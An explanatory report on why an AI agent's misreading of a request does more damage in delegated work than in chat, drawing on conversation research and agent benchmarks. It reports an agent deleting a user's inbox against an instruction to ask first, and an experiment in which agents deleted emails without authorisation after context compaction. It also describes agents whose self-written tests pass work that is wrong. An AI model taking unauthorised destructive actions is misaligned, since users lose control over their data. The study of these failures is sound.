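# Why misunderstanding costs more in delegated agent work than in chat

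## Chat, delegation and the ways an AI can get a request wrong

An AI system misreads a request when it acts on an interpretation the user did not intend. With a chatbot, the usual result is a wrong answer. An agent carries out tasks by operating software for the user, so the result may be edited files, sent messages and other finished work based on the wrong interpretation. Many people who build or study agents therefore expect misunderstanding to do more harm in delegated work than in chat. That expectation is plausible, but it combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

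Suppose a sales manager at a company whose fiscal year begins in February asks an AI for the third-quarter sales report. The manager means the third fiscal quarter, August to October, but the AI assumes the calendar quarter, July to September.

In a chat, the manager pastes in a year of monthly figures, and the AI replies with a table whose first row is July. The manager writes back that the company uses fiscal quarters, and the AI replies with the right table. Correcting the mistake takes one message, and nothing outside the conversation has changed.

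Now suppose the manager gives the same request to an agent that has access to the company's systems and follows the office routine for quarterly reports. The agent pulls the July to September figures from the sales database, adds up the totals, draws the charts, writes the report, updates the sales dashboard and emails the report to colleagues. Then it tells the manager that the report is out. When the manager opens the report and sees July, the dashboard already shows the wrong quarter and colleagues have the wrong totals, which some may have copied into their own work.

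Real systems make this mistake. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents look up financial data, includes a question about a loss that the gun maker Smith & Wesson booked in the fourth quarter of its 2015 fiscal year. That fiscal year ended in April, so the quarter fell early in calendar 2015, but the common error was to query the last quarter of the calendar year.

### Agents, actions, turns and runs

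In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the AI company Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it has finished or needs the user. Anthropic gives the example of an agent handling receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. Without access to that system, the same model could read the receipts but not file them.

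Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex works. A program sends a language model a text containing the user's request and other instructions. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run on the user's computer. The program executes any tool call, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool calls, and control then returns to the user.

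An *action* is one step an agent takes to inspect or affect its environment, such as editing a file, running a command or sending an email. A *turn* is one user message and everything the AI does before control returns to the user. A *run* is the whole sequence of actions an agent takes on one delegated task. A run may fit within one turn or span several if the user steps in.

A chatbot's turn is often just a reply, but an agent, as Bolin points out, could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands back control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off only around ten actions on average, though sometimes more than a hundred. The manager's report, with its few queries, edits and emails, is therefore an ordinary piece of delegation.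 The analysis covered only interactive sessions, so it probably understates how long agents work unattended.

### Ambiguity and missing information

Misreadings often begin with a request that is ambiguous or incomplete. "Third quarter" is ambiguous because it may refer to the calendar year or the fiscal year. *ROSE* (2026), a method for grading the database queries that AI systems write, gives the example of a "top seller", which may be the product with the most units sold or the one with the most revenue. *ROSE* accepts either answer as long as the system states which meaning it chose. "Send the report to the team" is incomplete if the agent's user belongs to four teams, because it doesn't specify which one.

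In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that agents handle these gaps differently. They removed details from complete task descriptions, sometimes by deleting a phrase and sometimes by replacing it with a vague one. Vague references such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. *LHAW* suggests that deleting a detail outright may make it easier for an agent to recognise that something is missing and ask. If so, the manager's wording is the more dangerous kind, because "third-quarter sales report" looks like a complete instruction.

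Whether a gap matters also depends on what else the agent can find out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request in its context. In this report, as in that paper, a request is *underspecified* if it and the available context do not settle which of several outcomes the user wants. (Pu and colleagues use the word only for missing information, but here it covers both kinds of gap.) Suppose the company's shared drive holds a guide that prescribes fiscal quarters for all sales reports. The phrase "third quarter" is still ambiguous, but the request is no longer underspecified for an agent that can open the drive.

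A misreading is therefore different from an underspecified request. An agent that never opens the guide can misread a request that the context had settled, while an agent with no guide can still guess "fiscal" and be right. *Misreading* here means only that the AI acted on an interpretation the user did not intend. It leaves open whose fault that was, since the manager could have typed one more word.

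### What a misreading is not

An *execution error* is a mistake in carrying out a request that the AI understood correctly. The agent might choose August to October, as the manager wanted, but count refunded orders as sales. The report would again be wrong, but asking the manager which quarter to use would not have helped. Checks that catch execution errors can also miss misreadings. An agent can find the refunds by checking its totals against the database, but if it has misread the quarter, it will check the July to September totals and find that they match.

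Misunderstanding a request and getting a fact wrong can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The question about Smith & Wesson contained the word "fiscal", but an agent that queried the calendar quarter may have thought the question meant that quarter, or it may have understood the question and got the company's dates wrong, and the query would be the same either way.

An agent can also lose an instruction it was given. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email, and it deleted her inbox anyway. The same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's explanation, quoted by Windows Central in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was that the real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*.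 When a session nears the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once, the software replaces the history with a shorter summary, which in this case left out Yue's instruction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they prompted it to continue without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the rule in 28 of those 30. The agent seems unlikely to have misread the rule, since it obeyed it in every session while the rule was still in its context. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the deletions either, because when the researchers restated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted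 emails in 13 sessions.

Finally, users change their minds. The manager may ask for fiscal quarters, receive them, and then decide that calendar quarters would allow a better comparison with a competitor. The work has to change just as it would after a misreading, and may take some of the same time and effort, but more care over the original request would not have prevented the change.

An agent can fail to keep track of changes to a request. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which a simulated user revised some requirements and withdrew others. Eight models fully solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when they received the final version directly, but between 18% and 26% when they had to work it out from the most heavily revised conversations. Length alone does not explain the drop. On a partial-credit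 measure, the models scored 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in conversations with as many turns but no revisions, and 0.469 in the revised ones. The models may have understood each message when it arrived and still let an old one influence the answer.

It can be hard to tell whether a user changed their mind or left out information. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) said they often didn't mention a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent go against it. We can't tell from the agent's log whether they had the preference all along or formed it when they saw the agent's choice.

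Researchers can tell most of these categories apart, at least when they have a full record of what the agent did. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sorted 170 failed runs by the first error from which the agent did not recover. They used separate labels for misinterpreting the user's goal, lacking information from the user, departing from instructions and making malformed tool calls. On a sample of 30 runs, three annotators reached an average agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

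Conversation logs provide weaker evidence. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied breakdowns in real programming sessions and found that roughly 27% involved a misread intention. For example, an agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. But when two of the researchers labelled the causes of 100 breakdowns, their labels matched exactly only 65% of the time. Counts of misreadings in real sessions therefore deserve more caution than the decimal places in the published tables suggest.

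### Four premises and a conclusion

With these distinctions in place, the case for treating misreadings as a bigger problem in delegated work runs as follows.

1. In chat, a misreading shows in the reply, and the user can correct it cheaply.
2. An agent does more work than a chatbot before anyone looks.
3. Much of that work depends on the part of the request that the agent misread.
4. Some of it the user cannot undo.

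The conclusion is that delegated work justifies more effort to prevent, expose or contain misreadings.

She and colleagues contrast chatbots, whose text a person reviews, with agents that may transfer money or send email before the user realises it. Pu and colleagues observe that asking a question takes little effort in conversation, while an agent that silently fills a gap may set off a chain of consequences. Both papers start from the contrast with chat, but their experiments cover only agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down on long tasks, describes such a chain, in which an agent picks the wrong sub-task early on and the later steps build on that choice.

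None of the premises is obviously true in every case. If the chatbot had labelled its table "Q3" without listing the months, the manager might have pasted the wrong total into a slide and never noticed. An agent may stop after only two actions. The report's layout and chart code would work equally well for August to October and for July to September. The manager can correct the dashboard, but can't take back what colleagues have already read. The following sections test each premise in turn.

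The step to the conclusion needs care as well, and a little arithmetic helps. Suppose that a misreading has probability *p* and costs *L* if nobody prevents it, and that some precaution costs *c* and prevents a fraction *q* of misreadings. The precaution is worth taking when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

The premises about unseen work, dependence and undoing are reasons to think that *L* is larger for an agent. They do not imply that agents misread requests more often, and the argument does not depend on this. The value of *p* might even be lower for an agent, since it can open the reporting guide that the manager forgot to mention.

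But *c* may be larger too. Pu and colleagues note that in a long task, a question interrupts the user and holds up the work until the answer comes, and that too many questions reduce the user's trust. In chat, the manager is already at the keyboard and can answer "fiscal" in a second. An agent that asks the same thing while the manager is in a meeting may have to wait until the meeting ends, so it has to weigh that delay against the chance of sending colleagues the wrong quarter.

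## How conversation catches a misunderstanding, and when it does not

The first premise is that a misreading in chat shows in the reply, and the user can correct it with little effort. Decades before chatbots, psychologists and sociologists studying human conversation explained why this should be so. Their explanation is good, but it depends on conditions that a chat with an AI may not meet.

### How people check that they are understood

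A listener may not understand a question just because the speaker has said it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, quote a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara then answers no. They needed the extra exchange to establish that she had understood him. Clark and Brennan call this process *grounding*, in which the people in a conversation try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

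The amount of evidence people want that they have been understood depends on the purpose of the conversation. A nod is enough for gossip, but someone taking down a telephone number usually repeats it. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers read the number back more than 70% of the time.

Silence is weak evidence of understanding, so speakers look for positive signs, such as continued attention, an "uh huh", or a reply that fits what they meant. In a text chat, where nobody can nod, they have to rely mostly on whether the reply fits.

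Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise the combined effort of both sides, rather than just their own. Saying something imperfect and seeing from the response whether it was misunderstood is often less work than composing a flawless sentence. On this view, typing only "third-quarter sales report" can be a sensible way to talk to someone who will answer at once.

Relying on the listener to catch problems makes less sense when replies are slow. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs that vary with the medium, including those of delay, of making a mistake and of repairing it. In face-to-face talk, a long pause to find the right words is a problem, but a misunderstanding is easy to repair. In letters and email, the writer can take all afternoon over a sentence, but a reader who misunderstands it will go on misunderstanding it until the next message, and Clark and Brennan note that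 faults "tend to snowball". They therefore expect people to revise before sending instead of relying on the reader to catch problems. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* adds that people using email establish mutual understanding in larger instalments than people who are speaking.

Chatting with a chatbot is much like the typed conversations that Clark and Brennan described in 1991, in which replies come quickly and stay on the screen. Giving an agent an afternoon's work is more like sending a letter, even if the user types the request into the same box.

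### Correcting someone in the third line

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses recordings of everyday talk to study *repair*, the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. Speakers fix most of their own slips before anyone else has a turn, but they can't fix a listener's misunderstanding that early because they don't know about it until the listener responds.

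In one of the transcripts, Zebrach's response lets Annie catch a misunderstanding. Annie asks Zebrach which ones are closed and which are open. Zebrach answers "Most of 'em" and begins to point them out. Annie cuts in to explain that she means the roads, not the shelters, and Zebrach says "Oh".

Annie was asking about the roads, but her question could also have meant the shelters, and she couldn't tell that Zebrach would take it that way until he answered. His pointing showed her the mistake, and she corrected him in the third line, before either of them had done anything about shelters or roads. If he had said only "Most of 'em", which fits both meanings, Annie might have gone away with a false belief about the roads.

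*Third turn repair* calls this pattern "third position repair" and describes it as the most common kind of repair to begin after the other person's turn. In *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff (1992) builds on it to argue that ordinary talk routinely shows how each person has understood the other, which also lets them notice and correct misunderstandings. Repair can fail, but Schegloff and colleagues report that it is quick and successful in the vast majority of cases.

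This mechanism requires only that the reply give the user evidence of how the AI took the request. The AI need not hold beliefs or understand in the way a person does. In the sales example, a table that starts in July gives the manager this evidence, as Zebrach's pointing did for Annie.

So repair in chat should be cheap when four conditions hold:

1. The reply is short enough for the user to take in.
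2. It exposes the interpretation behind it.
3. The user reads it before relying on it.
4. Nothing outside the conversation has changed in the meantime.

The manager's table meets all four conditions. A table headed "Q3" with a single total fails the second, and a table that the manager forwards unread fails the third. Chat guarantees only the fourth, and only until the user acts on the reply. The whole list also depends on the assumption that the correction works once the user has made it.

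### Failures that users never mention

Users often don't object to bad replies, which suggests that chat does not reliably expose misreadings. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from April 2023 to May 2024. It labelled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

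Two of the recurring patterns relate directly to the second condition. In what Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, but the reply is too plausible to expose the misreading, and neither side remarks on it. In the confidence trap, the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

The 79% figure overstates the problem for repair, though, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and a user who never writes again can't object. When Potts and Sudhof counted only conversations with several user messages, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%, which is a fairer figure but still high.

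A user who says nothing may still have noticed the misunderstanding. The most common pattern was the walkaway, in which the user leaves abruptly. Some of these users presumably saw that the answer was useless and went to a search engine, losing a minute. Researchers can't use the logs to distinguish them from users who copied the answer into an email.

Potts and Sudhof also tested whether the findings were an artefact of old models. They had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because the original users never saw the new replies. The drop is good evidence that newer models go wrong less often in chat, but the experiment could not measure how often people now notice when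 they do.

Whether a misunderstanding becomes visible seems to depend on the subject of the conversation. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can test a reply by running the code and many of them are experts. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. Someone who asked for a poem can only compare it with their sense of what they wanted, and may accept it even if it falls short.

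### Who asks first

A chatbot could make up for an opaque reply by asking a clarifying question first. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by using a language model to label each turn in logs from WildChat and Bing Chat. The AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 6% of theirs.

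Shaikh and colleagues summarise this by saying that models are three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. But they are comparing AI assistants with human users, and the people who played assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. On this measure, the chatbots were no worse than humans in the same role. Relative to users, though, they asked fewer follow-up questions, which seek more information rather than settle a doubt. Users asked about 16 times as many of these as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The datasets covered different tasks, so even this comparison is rough.

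People may not be the right standard in any case. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that humans don't commonly ask when language is ambiguous, and that when they do ask, they often act first and then check whether the result was right. Clark and Brennan's account would predict as much. Where a wrong guess shows up at once and costs little to put right, guessing is the efficient policy, and it is only as good as the check that follows. (When an agent should follow a different policy is a question for a later section.)

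Newer chatbots seem to guess less. In the 2,000 conversations that Potts and Sudhof replayed, the share of replies labeled as going ahead without clarifying fell from 39.5% in the originals to 21.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share labeled as making silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%.

### Corrections that do not take

Even if the user notices the misunderstanding, the premise holds only if the AI uses the new information. The best-known evidence against the premise concerns this step.

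In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. One problem gives the rate at which a boy makes snowballs and the rate at which they melt, and asks how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready. A language model playing the user then supplies the other facts, at most one per message. The AI could attempt an answer at any turn, and the conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the facts ran out.

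In more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction does not explain the drop.

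The models became less consistent as well as less able. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing facts with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers even after those facts had arrived. Two messages were enough to produce the effect in the two models the researchers tested for this.

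This is a serious problem for the idea that a follow-up message corrects a misunderstanding, but the simulated user never objected to anything. Whatever the AI answered, the simulated user supplied the next fact and left the AI to work out that the fact contradicted an earlier assumption. Annie, by contrast, told Zebrach which reading was wrong and which was right.

Two later experiments come closer to testing a correction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% with the full task in one message and 55.4% when the details arrived in pieces, so the basic result also holds in newer models. When the simulated user also proposed changing one requirement and then confirmed the change, accuracy fell by a further 5.6 percentage points.

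Most of the extra loss came from the additional conversation, and only about one point came from the change itself. In the control, where the user asked two questions about the same requirement and changed nothing, accuracy still fell by 4.4 points. Some errors did involve an old value. In one problem, the user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a paycheck, and Claude Sonnet 5 still calculated with 20%. Old values appeared in 31% of the new errors that followed an accepted change.

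Some results also suggest that the test setup accounts for part of the drop. On database queries, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% in the basic split version, which looks more like a limit imposed by the test than a weakness the five models share. On tasks that involve calling software tools, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, beat both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. On code, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%.

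*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models with simulated users who added details, revised them and switched between related tasks, making six changes in all. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on grade-school arithmetic. On a set of 50 real software problems, it fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of three problems. Three other models' scores fell to zero on the software problems, at least partly because the agents used up their allowance of tool calls.

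These results apply to particular models, and how models handle conversation can change. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but lose track of what the user wants. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this with a training method that uses a model's own single-message answers to teach it to handle instructions split across messages. With this training, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these experiments and may do better.

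Repair seems to go wrong in real chats as well as simulated ones. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues estimated a 12% chance that a user would try to fix a misunderstanding in a given turn, rising to 30% if the user had also tried in their previous turn. Some of this increase will be because hard requests cause trouble repeatedly, but it would be much smaller if the first correction always worked.

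Chat users can, however, open a new conversation and put everything they now know they need into one message. The 95.1% figure from Laban and colleagues suggests that this recovers nearly all of the lost performance. People already do something like it. WildChat users with several conversations restated a request from the previous half hour in 10.7% of their sessions. So even when an AI handles corrections badly, a misreading in chat may take only some copying and pasting to fix. Starting again is easy because the abandoned chat leaves nothing to clean up. An agent halfway through a task may already have left a good deal to clean up, as a later section discusses.

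### A wrong answer that looks right

The premise is hardest to defend when a chat user doesn't discover the misunderstanding in time. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long they have to appeal an eviction. The chatbot assumes the wrong state and answers 30 days, but the limit in the tenant's state is 10. The tenant files on day 20, and the court rejects the appeal.

The reply was short, the tenant read it before relying on it, and the chatbot did nothing outside the conversation. Only the second condition failed, but that was enough for the misunderstanding to go uncaught. The tenant may now lose their home, which is a far larger loss than a sales dashboard showing the wrong quarter. Similarly, a parent might ask for the right dose for a child who weighs 30, meaning pounds, and the chatbot might assume kilograms. If the dose is proportional to weight, the chatbot's answer would be more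 than double the correct dose.

Good grounding of the usual kind would not necessarily help. As *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out, grounding establishes that people understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, not that what follows is correct. The tenant asked a question and got a fitting answer, so the exchange looked successful to both sides.

The chatbot misread which state the tenant meant, and the tenant didn't need legal knowledge to catch that. They know which state they live in, so if the reply had named the state it applied to, they could have corrected it in the next message. If the chatbot had instead made an error of fact, such as picking the correct state but getting its deadline wrong, only someone who knew the law or looked it up could have noticed. People know what they meant even when they know nothing about the subject, so a reply that states its interpretation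 lets a layperson catch a misreading that would otherwise take an expert to spot.

If the tenant lets an agent file the appeal on day 20, the result is the same as in the chat. Another agent might prepare the papers on the first day, put the assumed state and deadline at the top, and wait for the tenant's reply. The tenant would need only a minute to correct a mistake in either, although this agent had done far more work than the chatbot.

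A misreading does little harm when the user can see it before it has any effect. Chat has an advantage here because a chatbot's words usually have to pass through a person before they change anything, and that person can object. This helps little if the reply contains nothing to object to. An agent can also give the user a chance to object. If the manager's agent had saved its report as a draft headed "July to September" and stopped there, the manager could have corrected it with one message, just as in the chat.

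## How one misreading grows into a large loss

The second and third premises are that an agent does more work than a chatbot before anyone looks, and that much of this work depends on the part of the request it misread. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the worry behind them in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued, against popular belief, that people can't always step in and redirect a machine they have built. A machine no cleverer than its operators can still escape their control if it works faster than they can follow, because their criticism may come too late to matter.

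Wiener's examples include the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and can't stop it, and a bottle factory that runs at maximum output. By the time the factory's owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted the business. Wiener warned that if we can't effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

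The apprentice knows that something is wrong but doesn't know the spell to stop it. The factory owner could switch the machines off on any day of those six months, but sees no reason to. Wiener compares this lack of information to ataxia, a condition in which people with healthy muscles can't stand because they can't sense the position of their own limbs. Like the factory owner, the sales manager can probably stop the agent but has no reason to while the report seems to be going well.

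### What the sales report costs

The owner's loss grows with every bottle, and the loss from an agent's misreading can grow in a similar way. The rough formula below for *L*, the loss from a misreading that nobody prevents, is only an illustration and doesn't come from the research literature.

*L* = *a* × *f* × *n* + *d* + *u* + *k*

- *n* is the number of actions the agent takes before someone notices the misreading.
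- *f* is the share of those actions that are dependent work, meaning work that has to change when the misread part of the request changes.
- *a* is the cost of one action.
- *d* is the user's time to notice the problem and restate the request.
- *u* is the cost of undoing what the agent did.
- *k* is whatever nobody can recover.

In chat, the manager sees the July row and types a correction, which takes perhaps a minute and a half. So *d* is 1.5 minutes and the other terms are close to zero.

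Suppose the agent takes 50 actions before the manager opens the finished report. Each action takes half a minute, and 80% of them depend on the quarter. That makes 40 actions to discard, or 20 minutes of machine time. The manager spends 15 minutes reviewing a useless report, 5 minutes restating the request and 10 minutes getting colleagues to delete the copies they received. If nobody has used the wrong figures yet, *k* is zero. The manager loses 30 minutes, 20 times as much as in chat, in addition to the 20 minutes of machine time.

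These numbers are guesses, but they show which terms matter. The table varies *n* and *f* and keeps the manager's time at 30 minutes. The last column counts a minute of machine time the same as a minute of the manager's time, which is reasonable if the manager spends that time waiting.

| Actions before detection (*n*) | Dependent share (*f*) | Machine time discarded | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
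| 10 | 80% | 4 minutes | 12% |
| 50 | 20% | 5 minutes | 14% |
| 50 | 80% | 20 minutes | 40% |
| 200 | 80% | 80 minutes | 73% |
| 500 | 80% | 200 minutes | 87% |

On these assumptions, discarded work becomes the larger part of the loss after 60 dependent actions. But people often delegate work so that they don't have to wait for it. If the manager is busy with something else and a minute of machine time matters only a tenth as much, the agent has to waste 600 actions before the discarded work outweighs the manager's half hour. (How long real runs are is a question for the next section.)

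Keeping the manager's time fixed is unrealistic, though. An agent that stops after 10 actions may not have emailed anyone, in which case *u* would be zero. An agent that takes 500 actions leaves more to read and may have copied the wrong total into more places. So I expect the second premise to matter mostly through the extra review and cleanup, and less through wasted computing.

The last term, *k*, need not depend on the length of the run. If the agent's second action is to send the wrong figures to an investor, the loss may be large even though the run has just started.

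### How much work depends on the misread part

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, also use the example of a quarterly report. Their agent spends 30 actions building the wrong table before it emerges that the user meant fiscal quarters. They define *commitment* as the fraction of the actions so far that causally depend on the missing information, which is the same idea as *f*. In their model, clarification loses value as commitment grows:

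value of clarification now ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment)

If 80% of the work so far depends on the quarter, telling the agent which quarter to use is at most a fifth as useful as it would have been at the start.

The amount of work that depends on a misunderstanding should grow faster for some gaps than for others. A misunderstanding about the goal affects nearly everything from the first action, as when the manager wanted a forecast and the agent is writing a summary of past sales. A missing data source affects only the steps that use the data, so the agent can do a fair amount of useful work without it. Gulati and colleagues tested this by withholding a piece of information and supplying it at set points in the run. The later they supplied it, the more work the agents wasted. They counted an action as wasted if it didn't appear in runs with the complete request. This probably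 overstates the waste, because an agent that explores a database with the wrong goal still learns how the database is organised.

In the model, committed work also can't be undone, which is too pessimistic for many computer tasks. If the agent wrote a script that pulls the figures, adds them up and draws the charts, it can change two dates and run the script again. Most of its actions depended on the quarter, but redoing them takes a minute. The third premise is therefore weaker for a wrong date than for a wrong goal, which may require a different script.

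### Two meanings of "compounding"

People often say that errors compound over a long run, meaning either that independent slips accumulate or that one early misreading causes a growing loss. These two kinds of loss are calculated differently.

Suppose an agent gets each action right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets 60 actions in a row right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 55%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this as *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *p* is the accuracy of one step and *t* the number of steps. Solving for length, an agent reaches a success rate *s* at about

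*t* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If each step is 99% accurate, the chance of a run without errors falls to half after 69 steps, compared with 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy. Small gains in reliability can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions by giving models the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. When they put wrong totals into the history, models that answered without reasoning first became more likely to make further mistakes, but models that reasoned first were not affected.

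Researchers still disagree about whether real tasks follow this curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent might have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports this kind of curve. It covers 10,664 runs, and a constant decay rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

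But Ord has since withdrawn the idea, because agents' failure rates seem to decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that comparing tasks of different lengths can't show whether they do. If a collection mixes easy tasks with nearly impossible ones, agents fail the nearly impossible ones early and the easy ones remain, so the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task.

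This arithmetic doesn't apply to the manager's report, because the agent misreads "third quarter" only once, at the start. If the chance of that is 5%, it is 5% whether the job takes 10 actions or 500. But with the numbers used above, the machine time a misreading would waste rises from 4 minutes to 200, so the expected waste rises from 12 seconds to 10 minutes. Longer tasks often come with longer requests, which are more likely to be misread because they contain more details, but the number of actions doesn't itself raise the chance of a misreading.

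Making an agent more accurate prevents slips but not this kind of misreading. An agent that made no slips would still report on the wrong quarter. Running it several times and comparing the results wouldn't reveal the mistake if it assumed calendar quarters every time.

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, found a similar pattern in software. Mehta had four models, now superseded, try to fix the same 50 bugs five times each. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but all five fixes failed on 19 of the bugs. For every model, most bugs had either five successes or none. Random slips would have produced more mixed results, and Mehta calls the cause "a fixed misreading rather than bad luck".

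I think that goes a little beyond the evidence, because a bug that is too hard for a model would also produce five failures. Mehta shows that the wrong fixes for one bug resemble each other far more than fixes for unrelated bugs do, but any five attempts at the same bug will probably edit similar code. Either way, agreement between runs is poor evidence that the agent understood the request.

Mehta also asked two of the models to state their understanding of the bug before editing anything. This barely changed the results. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5 from 44.4% to 46.0%. Nobody read the statements and objected, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when a user does.

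### Why the agent's own checks miss it

After an agent misreads a request, every later action can be correct for the wrong aim. If it reports on the wrong quarter, for example, its totals can still match the database, so checking them there won't reveal the mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes agents that drift away from the facts "while remaining internally consistent".

If the agent writes a test, the test is likely to contain the same assumption. It might check that the first date in the table is 1 July, and the table will pass. *TDD-Agent* (2026) shows how this can happen in a system that writes tests alongside its code. In most of the system's failures, the code passed the tests the system had written but failed tests it had not seen. The system had revised its code and tests together until they agreed, but both left out something the task required.

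An agent's own tests can be a poor guide to whether its work is correct. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten programming agents build software features in stages, each extending the last, and checked every stage with hidden tests. A stage passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent finished it with its own tests passing, and 45.2% of the time when the agent finished it with its own tests failing.

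In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code and its own tests covered every requirement and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. That category combines execution errors with misreadings, but it shows that a test can cover the right requirement and still check for the wrong result.

The errors then spread to later stages. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Some of this gap could be due to hard features, but when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. After a failed stage, the agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases.

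Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tried to separate the effect of undetected mistakes from that of messy AI-written code. They gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. The agents completed only 51% of the chains on average. When the earlier code had passed its checks, it made almost no difference whether an agent or a human had written it. When the earlier code contained an undetected mistake, the next request failed about twice as often.

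Requests that followed a mistake were harder to begin with, but this explains only part of why they failed more often. The same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the developers' own code. Having another AI review the work helped little, because the reviewers were right only 53% of the time. A single outside message after each failure, with no information except that verification had failed, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

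Both benchmarks used detailed specifications and fixed tests, so they measure how undetected errors spread, not how often agents misread an underspecified request. An agent with the manager's four-word request would have even less to check its work against.

### First mistakes and the mistakes that follow

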